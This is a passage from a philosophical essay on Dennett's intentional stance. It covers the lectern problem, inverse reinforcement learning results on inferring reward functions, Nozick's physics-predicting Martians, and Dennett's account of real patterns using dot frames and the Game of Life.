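The philosopher Mark Richard later argued that Dennett could not solve this "lectern problem". Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, replied that no single successful prediction counts for much, and with the lectern we just make the same prediction over and over. People impress us because we can make up any number of predictions about them on the spot, just by asking what it would be rational for them to do, and most of these come true far more often than chance would allow.

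### Predictive gain

Dennett's reply suggests a test in which we state a rival description of the thing, without beliefs or goals, and see how much better we can predict the thing by ascribing them to it. This improvement is the *predictive gain*. Researchers have since proposed numerical measures of how well a goal predicts behaviour, but several of Dennett's own examples are simple enough to judge without one.

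The rival description of the lectern is that heavy furniture stays where it is unless somebody moves it. Ascribing a desire to stay put adds no correct predictions to this, and may add a wrong one. If two porters carry the lectern into the corridor, something that wanted above all to stay where it was should resist, or at least try to get back.

Ascribing a goal is slightly more useful for lightning than for the lectern. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so you can protect an underground water pump by giving the lightning a better and more obvious path. A householder who knows nothing about electricity can act on this advice, and would do worse by assuming that lightning strikes at random. But the ascribed goal has no advantage over an electrician's knowledge of how current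 flows. The word "tricked" adds nothing to that knowledge, because it only labels the cases where the ascribed goal gave the wrong prediction.

Dennett also says that once a clam believes there is danger about, it won't relax its grip on its shell until it is convinced that the danger has passed. A simpler description might be that a clam shuts when something disturbs it and opens after a quiet spell. If that covers what clams do, ascribing a belief adds nothing. But if many different signs of danger make a clam shut, and it stays shut longer after the more serious ones, "it believes there is danger" would sum up a good deal that the simpler description leaves out. Only someone who has studied clams can say which is the case.

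The child who held a candle under the thermostat could predict what the furnace would do by supposing that the thermostat had been fooled. An engineer who knows that the circuit closes at 19°C and opens at 21°C makes the same prediction, and gains nothing by also ascribing a belief and a goal to the thermostat.

### The choice of rival description

Whether the thermostat passes therefore depends on which rival description is compared with the intentional one. Dennett saw this problem, and called the intentional interpretation of a thermostat a "handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people with little mechanical aptitude, which engineers can do without. But he thought even the cleverest engineers may be unable to think clearly about a remote-controlled space probe unless they treat it as wanting and trying. He answered that how well the stance works is still an objective matter.

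That answer is only partly satisfying, because the test doesn't specify which rival description to use. Once you have chosen one, anyone can check the predictive gain and get the same result. But if the rival is weak enough, even the lectern passes, since someone who had never seen furniture and didn't know whether it moved by itself would predict the lectern better after hearing that it likes to stay where it is. Nothing passes against a complete physical description, including people.

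A sensible compromise is to choose the best description that somebody could use in practice. This excludes the lectern, but also the simple thermostat, which Dennett wanted to keep as an intentional system, though as "degenerate" a case as he could imagine.

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Dennett's other complaint, that we tailored the lectern's desires to fit its behavior, doesn't depend on a rival description. It has an exact counterpart in a field of machine learning called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each state of the world, and the computer searches for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out the reward function from the policy, a mathematical version of inferring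 what someone wants from what they do.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) found that even when an agent's behaviour is known to be optimal, a large set of reward functions fits it. One of them is zero everywhere. If every action in every state earns nothing, then every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal, so any behaviour is consistent with an agent that doesn't care about anything.

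Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. The zero reward does badly by this standard because it makes all policies equally good. They also added an adjustable penalty, which, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. They described these rules as natural heuristics and didn't claim that the chosen reward must be the agent's real one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, reports a later criticism that such methods require the observed behaviour to beat every alternative by a fixed margin.

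The lectern is an extreme case because it can do only one thing. No alternative behaviour could score higher, so every reward function fits it equally well. It could be staying put because it wants to remain at the centre of the civilised world, or because it wants to go to Paris but can't move.

### A maximiser and a minimiser

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. People make systematic mistakes, so anyone who infers their goals has to work out the reward function *R* and the *planner* *p* together. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and it includes any biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

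Dennett's mouse gives us an example with two actions. A mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. It always goes to the cheese. Here are three pairs that fit this behaviour and one that doesn't:

| Planner | Reward | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | +1 for cheese, 0 otherwise | Left | Right |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 for cheese, 0 otherwise | Left | Right |
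| Goes to the cheese whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Left | Right |
| Picks the highest reward | +1 for going left, 0 otherwise | Left | Left |

If you only see the mouse when the cheese is on the left, all four pairs fit. Moving the cheese to the right rules out the mouse that likes going left, but no arrangement of the cheese will distinguish the other three. The mouse in the second row hates cheese but always chooses the wrong way to avoid it, so it does exactly what the cheese-lover does in every maze.

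For the mouse, the first two rows may be the same hypothesis in different notation, since minimising a negative reward is the same calculation as maximising a positive one. This is less convincing for people, because we sometimes describe them as bad at getting what they want. Someone who loses at chess every week may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well, and anyone trying to help him would need to know which.

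Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this holds in general. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy when given that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward. They also assumed that the observer knows the policy perfectly and so can predict everything the agent will do. Even this perfect prediction, which is as much as Dennett could ask for, doesn't restrict what the agent might want.

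### Simplicity doesn't pick out the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that simplicity favours the wrong pairs. Preferring simpler hypotheses is a natural response to silly ones like the cheese-hating mouse, but it is therefore not a reliable way to rule them out. McCarthy's economy criterion, which favours ascribing fewer beliefs, is a preference of this kind.

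Their argument has two steps. If you have a program for any compatible pair, you can get the policy by running the planner on the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three silly pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy, since you can build each of them from it with a few extra lines of code:

- a planner that always produces the policy, with a reward of zero;
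- a planner that takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else;
- the same thing with both signs reversed, so that the planner seeks the lowest reward.

These are therefore among the simplest pairs. The middle one is a mathematical version of the lectern trick, because it ascribes to the agent a desire to do exactly what it does.

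The pair we would consider reasonable is probably more complicated. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for things, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this pair is more complicated but left the claim as a conjecture. They did prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in the reasonable pair produces a pair of about the same complexity with exactly the opposite goals.

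The result depends on the programming language. You could invent one in which the right pair has the shortest description, but only if you already knew the right pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three silly pairs, but other pairs could split the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

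This also limits McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking, which Dennett endorsed in a footnote to *True Believers*. Reversing both signs is the kind of symmetry that McCarthy allowed as a rare exception, and no amount of extra text will break it.

An agent's beliefs can also make its goal hard to infer. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he has the tens. She is rational in both cases, though the two goals are exact opposites. You could learn more by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but to interpret that, you would again have to assume something about how rational she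 is. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They think people must share some of them, since we often agree about what others want.

### Adding assumptions

Most later work makes an assumption about the planner. A common one is that the agent is *noisily rational*, meaning it usually picks the better option but sometimes a worse one, with probabilities that follow a fixed formula. This rules out the minimiser but still doesn't identify the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why, using a result from 2002. You can add a bonus when the agent arrives in a state and subtract it, suitably adjusted, when the agent leaves, without changing any of its choices.

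Observing the same agent in different circumstances can remove most of this remaining freedom, provided that you already know how the agent turns its goals into actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that if a noisily rational agent keeps the same reward function in sufficiently different environments, its behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. The same is true if you can observe the agent both when it cares more about the future and when it cares less.

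Another approach is to learn from examples how behaviour relates to reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does this using cases in which the reward is known. For instance, if you know that drivers don't want to hit obstacles, you can estimate how skilled they are from how often they hit them. The normative assumption is now that the agent you are studying errs in the same way as the ones you learned from.

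Knowing an agent's goal, and that it is perfectly rational, may not be enough to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each one works on its present patients. Treatment A succeeds 60% of the time and treatment B 40%, so the AI prefers A. Suppose its next patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The AI's model of the disease might predict that A will succeed 80% of the time and B 20%, or that A will succeed 40% of the time and B 80%. Both models fit everything observed so far, so an observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues proved that an observer can sometimes rule out some choices in advance, and that this is easier when the new condition was already common in the old data.

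Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more pessimistic. They replace the mouse with a "cheese-craving stone", which can't move, so it behaves the same whether it is pursuing the cheese perfectly or acting at random. They grant that one existing measure may exclude the stone, because it gives a score of zero for any goal a system can't affect. But they think other cases will depend on how we choose to model them, such as whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system.

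This seems too strong. How well a stated model fits a system is objective, and we can answer some of their questions by swapping the cheese for something else and watching the mouse. Their examples do show that a measurement depends on a list of candidate goals that somebody has to write.

### Keeping the lectern out

The assumption of rationality does nothing to exclude the lectern, which Dennett stipulated to be fully rational. It excludes the cheese-hating mouse.

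Limits on admissible goals help only a little. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes Dennett's rule that a system's desires are the ones it ought to have, given its biological needs and the practicable ways of meeting them. This works well for animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are usually reasonable guesses, whereas a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. A lectern has no biological needs, but neither does a thermostat, and for artefacts Dennett looks to the designer's purposes instead. Whoever designed the lectern presumably meant it to stand still. We can therefore dismiss the lectern's supposed beliefs about the civilised world, but we can't rule out a simple desire to stay put.

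New situations rule out the claim that the lectern wants to stay put, as long as we settle its beliefs and desires beforehand. When porters carry the lectern into the corridor, it doesn't resist or try to return. A defender of the claim can reply that the lectern knows resistance is useless, or that it now thinks the corridor is the centre of the civilised world. Either reply fits what happened, but only because the defender chose it afterwards. If the defender says from the start that the lectern can't do anything about its position, then its desire doesn't affect what we should expect, and a desire to be in Paris would fit its behaviour equally well.

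The thermostat passes all of these tests. It can send either of two messages, its goal is the one its designers intended, and a child who has already decided what it believes can correctly predict what it will do when the candle comes near. The only point against it is that the engineer can make the same prediction from the switching rule.

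## Martians who can predict us from physics alone

In *True Believers*, Dennett reports an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose that beings of vastly superior intelligence arrive from Mars and can predict everything people do by calculating how subatomic particles will move. They would need neither the intentional stance nor the design stance. They could predict us without ascribing beliefs to us, just as a clever engineer can predict a simple thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. Where we see brokers and bids on Wall Street, they would see only moving particles, but they would know days in advance what ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average.

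We can set out the argument like this:

1. An engineer can predict a simple thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, so from the engineer's point of view it isn't a believer.
2. The Martians can predict people without ascribing beliefs to them.
3. So from the Martians' point of view, people aren't believers either.
4. We have no other practical way to predict one another, so from our point of view people are believers.
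5. Whether people have beliefs therefore depends on the intellectual limits of whoever is observing them. It isn't an objective fact about people.

The same argument applies to desires. Dennett accepted the second premise, because he thought that physics could in principle predict any system, leaving aside some complications from quantum mechanics. He rejected the first, because the engineer's choice not to take the intentional stance towards the thermostat doesn't change how well the stance would work.

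This blocks the argument, but the Martians could still say that the intentional stance is a rule of thumb for slow thinkers and that they lose nothing by ignoring it. Dennett therefore tried to show that they would miss something.

### An order for 500 shares

Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker decide to order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But the market would have carried on in the same way if he had dialled with a different finger or worded the order differently, or if another broker had placed it. There are indefinitely many physical ways to order 500 shares. Dennett says that if the Martians don't see that any of them would have had the same effect on the market, they have failed to see a real pattern in the world.

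Dennett compares the order for shares to a spark plug. You can screw various devices into the same socket without affecting how the engine runs, and anyone who doesn't realise this hasn't understood what an engine is. In his view, society has "sockets" too, where any way of ordering the shares has about the same effect. There are also points at which what people do next depends on whether they believe or want a certain thing, and not on any of the other ways in which they may differ.

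A Martian might reply that he can calculate this too, by changing the finger movements, running the physics again and finding that the market does the same thing. But if he does this often enough, he will have a huge collection of physically different events with the same effect, and he will need a way to say what they have in common. The obvious answer is that they are all orders for 500 shares, but he can't say that without mentioning what the broker is asking for.

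Because the intentional stance ignores physical detail, we can also use it to predict long chains of events. Dennett imagined the US Secretary of State announcing that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like this had ever happened, but anyone could predict that the President would consult the Cabinet and dismiss the Secretary, that reporters would write about it, and that people would read the editorials and write to the editors.

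### Mrs Gardner's telephone call

Dennett then imagined a Martian and an Earthling competing to predict events. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She greets someone as "dear", asks whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop on the drive and two human beings will get out, one of them holding a paper bag containing a bottle of alcoholic fluid.

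The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating an enormous number of interactions that the Earthling knows nothing about. For instance, the car has to slow down at an intersection five miles from the house or it will hit another vehicle. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how the Earthling knew that the person who left the car to buy the bottle would get back in.

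An audience member in Oxford objected that the Martian need not be surprised. The Earthling is made of particles too, so a Martian who included him in the calculation would have predicted his prediction. Dennett agreed, but said that as the Martian wrote out his results, the Earthling's prediction would appear word by word, as if on a Ouija board. The Martian would still be baffled that this chunk of mechanism could produce a true sentence about the car when it was so cut off from the events the Martian had needed to know about.

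This answer works only if the Martian recognises the Earthling's output as a true sentence. If he saw it merely as a physical signal, it wouldn't baffle him. Dennett admitted a related flaw in his story: a Martian who competes with an Earthling already treats him as believing his own prediction and wanting to win, so it is odd that he doesn't see other people the same way. To fix this, Dennett suggested that the Earthling could learn the Martian language and disguise himself as a Martian.

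The disguise fixes the flaw in the story, but Dennett thought the flaw was instructive. Beings who observe, theorise, predict and communicate must at least treat *themselves* as having beliefs and goals. So the Martians must have these concepts, even if they fail to apply them to us. With these concepts, they could try the intentional stance on us and find that it works, though the fact that they have the concepts doesn't prove that people are believers.

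### Two boxes joined by a wire

In the telephone story, the Martian still has a possible explanation, because the man's brain caused both the call and the drive home, and the Martian can trace each step from one to the other. In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) described a case in which someone can trace every step but still cannot explain the result.

Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*. A long copper wire connects it to box B, which has a red, a green and an amber light. Scientists find that pressing *a* makes the red light flash and pressing *b* makes the green light flash, with no exceptions in a few billion trials. When they tap the wire, they find that each press sends a string of 10,000 bits, and that the string is different every time. If they change even one bit on the way, the amber light nearly always comes on.

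Each box contains an ordinary computer with a gigantic program. The scientists can follow any string through box B, step by step, and see why a particular light came on. But they can't find anything that all the red strings have in common, and they can't tell what colour a new string will produce without working through what box B would do with it. They also discover that the wrong light comes on about once in a billion presses.

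Eventually the two programmers who built the boxes explain how they work. Each had spent years filling a database with truths about the world, one of them in a Swedish version of the programming language Lisp. When someone presses *a*, box A picks a sentence that is true according to its database, translates it into English and sends it. Box B translates the sentence into its own language and flashes red if it is true according to box B's database. Button *b* sends a falsehood. An amber light means the string isn't a proper English sentence. Anyone who knows this can make box B flash red by encoding a remark such as "Whales don't fly".

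Dennett conceded that a hopelessly complicated description of the bits, with no mention of meaning, would also pick out the red strings. A critic could correctly define a red string much more briefly, as any string that makes box B's program output a 1, but that doesn't explain why box A, a different machine running a different program, keeps producing such strings. The boxes agree because their databases are both largely true of the same world, and we can't say that without talking about what the strings mean.

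The fable is better than the telephone story because nobody in it needs to be ignorant of any physical fact. In *Get Real*, Dennett applied it directly to beings who can calculate everything, saying that they would see the simple regularity in their own predictions but couldn't explain it without the intentional stance. But the fable is about belief and truth, and neither box has to want anything, so the stockbroker is still Dennett's better example of a pattern that involves desire.

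### Interests, computing power and rival descriptions

To say that beliefs and desires "depend on the observer" can mean at least three things, and Dennett gave a different answer to each.

Dennett accepted that ascription depends on the predictor's interests. You can take the physical stance towards an intelligent being, even yourself, if that suits your purpose, but not all the time if you also want to learn what other people know. He even allowed that two cultures with different interests might ascribe quite different beliefs to the same person. Whether each culture's way of ascribing beliefs successfully predicts the person would still be a matter of fact.

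Dennett denied that having beliefs depends on the predictor's computing power. He thought it would be intolerable if a person were a believer for one observer but not for another, cleverer one. If the Martians took the intentional stance towards the stockbroker, it would work as well for them as it does for us. They have less reason to use it, but that doesn't affect whether the stockbroker has beliefs.

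Dennett's position on the *rival description* is more complicated. He disqualified the lectern partly because we learn nothing new about it by taking the intentional stance. But the Martians could say the same about the stockbroker. If having a complete alternative description is enough to disqualify the lectern, it should disqualify the stockbroker too.

Dennett needs a difference between the two alternatives, and *Get Real* suggests one. In it he granted that an unimaginably long but finite list of physical conditions would give every prediction that the intentional stance gives. "So what?" he asked. We could replace "is a herbivore" or "is hemoglobin" with the same kind of list, and nobody would conclude that herbivores aren't real. But the lectern has a very short rival description, namely that heavy furniture stays where it is.

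So Dennett accepted that we must compare an ascription with other descriptions, but denied that an exhaustive physical description is automatically better. This means the length of the rival description matters. Dennett had already made a similar point in 1991, when he defined patterns by how far they compress data. It also means that the definition of a believer he gave in *True Believers* is incomplete, because reliable prediction from the intentional stance isn't enough if a description as short as the lectern's predicts equally well.

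### Measuring others against ourselves

Stich thought that ascription depends on the observer in another way, unrelated to intelligence. Dennett's method starts from what a rational agent ought to believe and do. Stich objected that people often fall short of this standard and that we have no trouble saying how. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. An ideally rational agent could not make a mistake in arithmetic, so on a strict reading of Dennett's theory we couldn't describe the boy as making one.

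Stich compared two factory workers. Oscar's job is to stop dangerous operations. One day there is an explosion. Oscar's data had logically implied an equation that any competent safety engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble, but nobody could have known this until six months later, when a Cambridge professor proved the theorem that shows it. Otto's job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. He says that he had memorised the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation.

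Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they knew. We accept Oscar's excuse, but we suspect that Otto has a hidden motive or is lying. Stich explained that we can imagine ourselves making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's. When we ascribe beliefs, we compare people with ourselves rather than with an ideal. When we say that someone believes it is raining, we mean that they are in a state similar to the one that would make *us* sincerely say "It is raining". Part of the similarity is in what they would infer from it.

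If Stich is right, the Martians might be unable to ascribe beliefs to us because they reason too differently from us, however fast they calculate. We might be unable to ascribe beliefs to them for the same reason.

Dennett's early answer, which Stich quotes, was that we shouldn't build mistakes into the definition of belief. He compared setting a permitted amount of error to adding a chess rule that allows up to a certain number of illegal moves per game. He later conceded that people learn from experience how others tend to go wrong and adjust their predictions, but insisted that they add these corrections to a basic framework of what it would be rational to think and do. In *Get Real*, he argued that we can't be relying on a large stock of learned psychological laws, because nobody teaches them to us.

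This is a reasonable account of where our predictions start. But if we accept it, Stich is right about the lemonade stand, where we rely on knowing that children are bad at sums rather than on knowing what a perfect reasoner would do. Stich also doubted that the ideal is well defined. For example, it is hard to say what it means to ask whether Descartes should have believed his own theory that vortices carry the planets around.

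But Stich's view doesn't make belief subjective. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, discuss the general idea that when Smith says "John believes that it's raining", he means that John is in the state that would normally make Smith say that it's raining. They point out that John either is or isn't in such a state. The ascription mentions Smith, but it can still be plainly true, just as "John is taller than Smith" can be.

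Fodor and Lepore also gave a reason to doubt the idea. In their example, Smith's three-year-old hears him talking about the distinction between analytic sentences, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic sentences, which are true because of how the world is. The child correctly thinks that Smith has beliefs about this that the child could not express. But if having a belief means being in a state that would make the *child* say something, Smith can't have such beliefs. The same problem would arise for a human who wondered what the Martians thought about physics.

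### Predictive convenience

Stich suspected that on Dennett's view beliefs and desires are "mere computational conveniences", and that we could not go on thinking of ourselves as moral agents if this were true. Dennett had indeed once called beliefs and desires "idealized fictions in an action-predicting, action-explaining calculus". As late as 1987, in a passage that Fodor and Lepore quote, he described an emerging consensus among interpretationists that, strictly speaking, beliefs do not exist.

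Dennett also said that beliefs are *abstracta*, things we arrive at by calculation, rather than hidden objects that a theory posits. He argued for this with a story in which Jacques shoots Pierre dead in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests Jacques, Tom reads about it in the *Times* and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four then believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but their experiences have been so different that we shouldn't expect them to share one inner state. Stich replied that their inner states need only be similar enough for the purposes of the conversation.

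An abstraction can still be a matter of fact. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett gives the example of the center of population of the United States, the point with as many inhabitants to the north as to the south and as many to the east as to the west. It isn't a physical object, and most people have no use for it, but a person can be wrong about where it is.

"Predictive convenience" therefore describes why Dennett thinks people take the intentional stance, but not what he thinks makes an ascription true. The Martians don't find it convenient to treat the stockbroker as wanting shares, yet on Dennett's view the stockbroker still wants them. Some of Dennett's more fictional-sounding remarks are hard to reconcile with this, but *True Believers* is the better guide to his position. It distinguishes a pattern in what people do, which Dennett considered beyond serious doubt, from a matching pattern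 of sentence-like states in the brain. He expected some loose version of the brain pattern to exist, but he didn't think the pattern in behavior depended on it.

Mölder, another interpretationist, also says in *Mind Re-ascribed* that his theory of ascription is neither instrumentalism nor fictionalism, and that we shouldn't explain correct ascription by appealing to an ideal interpreter. McCarthy broadly agreed with Dennett, but in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) he wondered whether Dennett's justification was "overly pragmatist". He wanted more analysis of how beliefs are physically represented, although he thought most of this analysis would be compatible with the ancient Greek belief that thinking takes place in the liver.

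"Convenience" fits the thermostat much better than it fits the stockbroker. Nozick's comparison between engineers and Martians is misleading because engineers use the design stance, and their rule for when a thermostat switches already covers thermostats with different mechanisms. An engineer who ignores the thermostat's goal may overlook what it has in common with a device that cools a room by opening windows. But she can describe the similarity by calling both devices temperature regulators, without saying that either wants anything.

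Someone who knows a thermostat's switching rule loses no predictions and hardly any explanation by not ascribing beliefs to it. McCarthy noted in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* that thermostat repairmen also manage with the design and physical stances. Nobody has a comparable rule for predicting what Dennett's stockbroker will do.

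## Dot patterns and a chess player made of cells: when a pattern is real

Dennett said that Martians who ignored what the stockbroker wanted would miss a real pattern. In *Real Patterns*, he explained what makes a pattern real, starting with pictures made of dots because people can agree about those more easily than about minds. He argued that if a moderate realism is right about the dots, it may well be right about beliefs too.

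### Six frames of dots

Each picture, or *frame*, has ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along every row, which makes five black squares with white gaps between them, a pattern Dennett called *bar code*. The program also adds noise, so some dots come out the wrong colour. Dennett made six frames, A to F, and changed only the amount of noise. D is almost perfect, A and C have 25% noise, and F looks like static, even though the same program produced it.

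To decide whether a frame contains a pattern, Dennett considered how many bits it would take to send the frame to someone else. You can always send a *bit map*, which gives the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if the shortest program that produces it is about as long as the series itself. Dennett adapted this definition to say that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

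A shorter description of frame D would be "bar code, except for dots 57, 88, ...". How much this saves depends on how you list the exceptions. It takes 10 bits to pick out one dot among 900, so nine exceptions take 90 bits if you list them one by one. Ninety exceptions would take 900 bits, which is no shorter than the bit map. But if you and the receiver share a numbered list of all the ways to choose 90 dots from 900, you can send a single number, which takes log₂ of the number of ways, or about 418 bits. You need about 10 more bits to say how many exceptions there are.

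| Noise | Wrong dots | Bits to list them one by one | Bits to send a single number | Single number plus the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 418 | 428 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 725 | 735 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 895 | 905 |

The bar-code rule itself takes a few more bits in every row. At 25% noise, the better method still saves about 160 bits, although anyone who tried only the obvious method would conclude there was nothing to save. This is why Dennett didn't require that anyone find the shorter description. At 50% noise, the rule saves nothing because each dot is as likely to be wrong as right.

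Ordinary file compression shows the same gradual change. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse compressed six 65 KB checkerboard images. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* gives the compressed sizes, from the least to the most noisy image, as 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

Dennett argued that you can't shorten the message by naming the frames and sending just a name, such as the letter F. The system of names has to cover every possible frame, and it takes 900 bits to name one frame among 2⁹⁰⁰.

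Frame F may technically have a pattern, because Dennett's computer made its noise with a pseudo-random number generator, a short routine that always produces the same series from the same starting value. If the whole program and its starting value fit into fewer than 900 bits, F has a description short enough to pass the test. Noise from coin tosses would almost certainly have no description shorter than 890 bits. There are fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ such descriptions and 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so fewer than one frame in a thousand can have one.

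No general procedure can identify these frames, because the length of a string's shortest description is not computable, as Gładziejewski (2025) notes in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*. You can show that a pattern exists by producing a shorter description, but failing to find one doesn't show that there is no pattern.

Observers differ in which patterns they notice. If we rewrote frame B as a string of hexadecimal digits, we would find it very hard to tell from a random string, though the bars would still make it compressible. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game at a glance, but do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that we miss, and on Dennett's view those patterns are already there.

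### Two people betting on the next dot

People often don't need an exact copy. For someone who only cares that a frame shows bar code with 25% noise, A and C have the same pattern, although many of their dots differ.

Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the bar code pattern and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and expects to be wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says that his pattern is more real than Jones's. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his pattern is easier to use, which lets him make more bets.

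Suppose they bet £1 at a time at even odds. If Jones is right 70% of the time, he gains 40p per bet on average, while Brown gains 90p. But if Jones can make three bets in the time Brown needs for one, he gains £1.20 on average while Brown gains 90p. Both do much better than chance, so neither is under an illusion. Which pattern is better to use depends on how serious mistakes are and how much time there is to calculate. Engineers make a similar choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

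### A chess player in the Game of Life

Dennett's next example was the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a simple world that changes over time. It is a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. At each step, a cell becomes or stays on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are on, and is otherwise off.

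If three cells in a row are on and everything around them is off, the middle cell has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on. The end cells have only one each, so they go off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three each, so they come on. The row becomes a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again.

A *glider* is a group of five cells that regains its shape every four ticks, one cell further down and one cell further to the right. Gliders aren't part of Conway's rule, and no cell ever moves. To find where a glider will be after 400 ticks by applying the rule, you would have to check at least the 25 cells in and around it at every tick, which is 10,000 checks. If you treat the glider as a moving object, you divide 400 by four and predict that it will be 100 cells further down and 100 further right. You will be wrong if it hits something on the way, such as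 an eater, an object that can destroy a glider in four ticks.

Objects like these can in principle form a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the machine would fill a screen three kilometres across. Dennett imagined a configuration like this playing chess against itself.

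If you take the physical stance, you apply Conway's rule to every cell at every tick and never make a mistake. But Dennett supposed that predicting a move this way would take a few hundred thousand ticks. For 10¹³ cells and 300,000 ticks, you would have to apply the rule 3 × 10¹⁸ times.

From the design stance, you can follow gliders and eaters instead of cells, or save still more work by following the Turing machine's symbols and states. Your predictions may fail if stray debris breaks one of the parts.

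From the intentional stance, you can work out White's best move in your head and predict that White will play it. Debris or a weakness in the chess program could still make the prediction wrong.

The saving is enormous, but it isn't quite the same kind as with the frames. You can reconstruct every dot from "bar code, except for these dots", but you can't reconstruct 10¹³ cells from "White will take the queen". To connect that prediction with the grid at all, you need a key matching groups of cells to moves, and even then you can predict only the few groups that stand for the next move. Dennett was content with inexact descriptions that preserve the pattern we care about. But since the chess description and the bit map don't convey the same information, the bit map is no longer an obvious standard of comparison.

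### Two interpretations of Ella

Dennett then brought Brown and Jones back to interpret a person, Ella. They agree about most, but not all, of what she believes and wants. When both make correct predictions, both interpretations look good, and when both are wrong, each attributes the error to noise. When their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is. These cases may offer nothing that would help either of them improve his interpretation.

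Suppose Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and Brown is right. Dennett denied that even a mistake this serious has to show that Brown's interpretation was better. Jones can treat it as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order steak or lobster. In the last moments before she acted, the evidence would certainly have favoured Brown. But to find such evidence earlier, they would have had to study the details of her brain and body, and so give up the intentional stance.

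Dennett claimed that two interpretations of Ella could both be compact and reliable over the long run and still disagree about crucial cases, with no deeper fact to settle which of them described her real beliefs. But he also held that some interpretations fail so badly that their defenders have to invent absurd beliefs for her to save them, for example that the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil.

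In *True Believers*, Dennett defines belief by the most predictive interpretation, so if two interpretations tie, his definition doesn't determine what someone believes where they differ. Ella still objectively has beliefs and desires, since both interpretations work. McCarthy would have credited her only with the beliefs that every reasonably good interpretation gives her, which might leave out the most important ones.

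Davidson also accepted that more than one interpretation could fit a person equally well, but he thought this was as harmless as measuring temperature in either Fahrenheit or Celsius. Dennett thought this was a bad comparison, because 32°F and 0°C are the same temperature and people who use different scales never have to bet against each other, whereas Brown and Jones do.

### Where the order comes from

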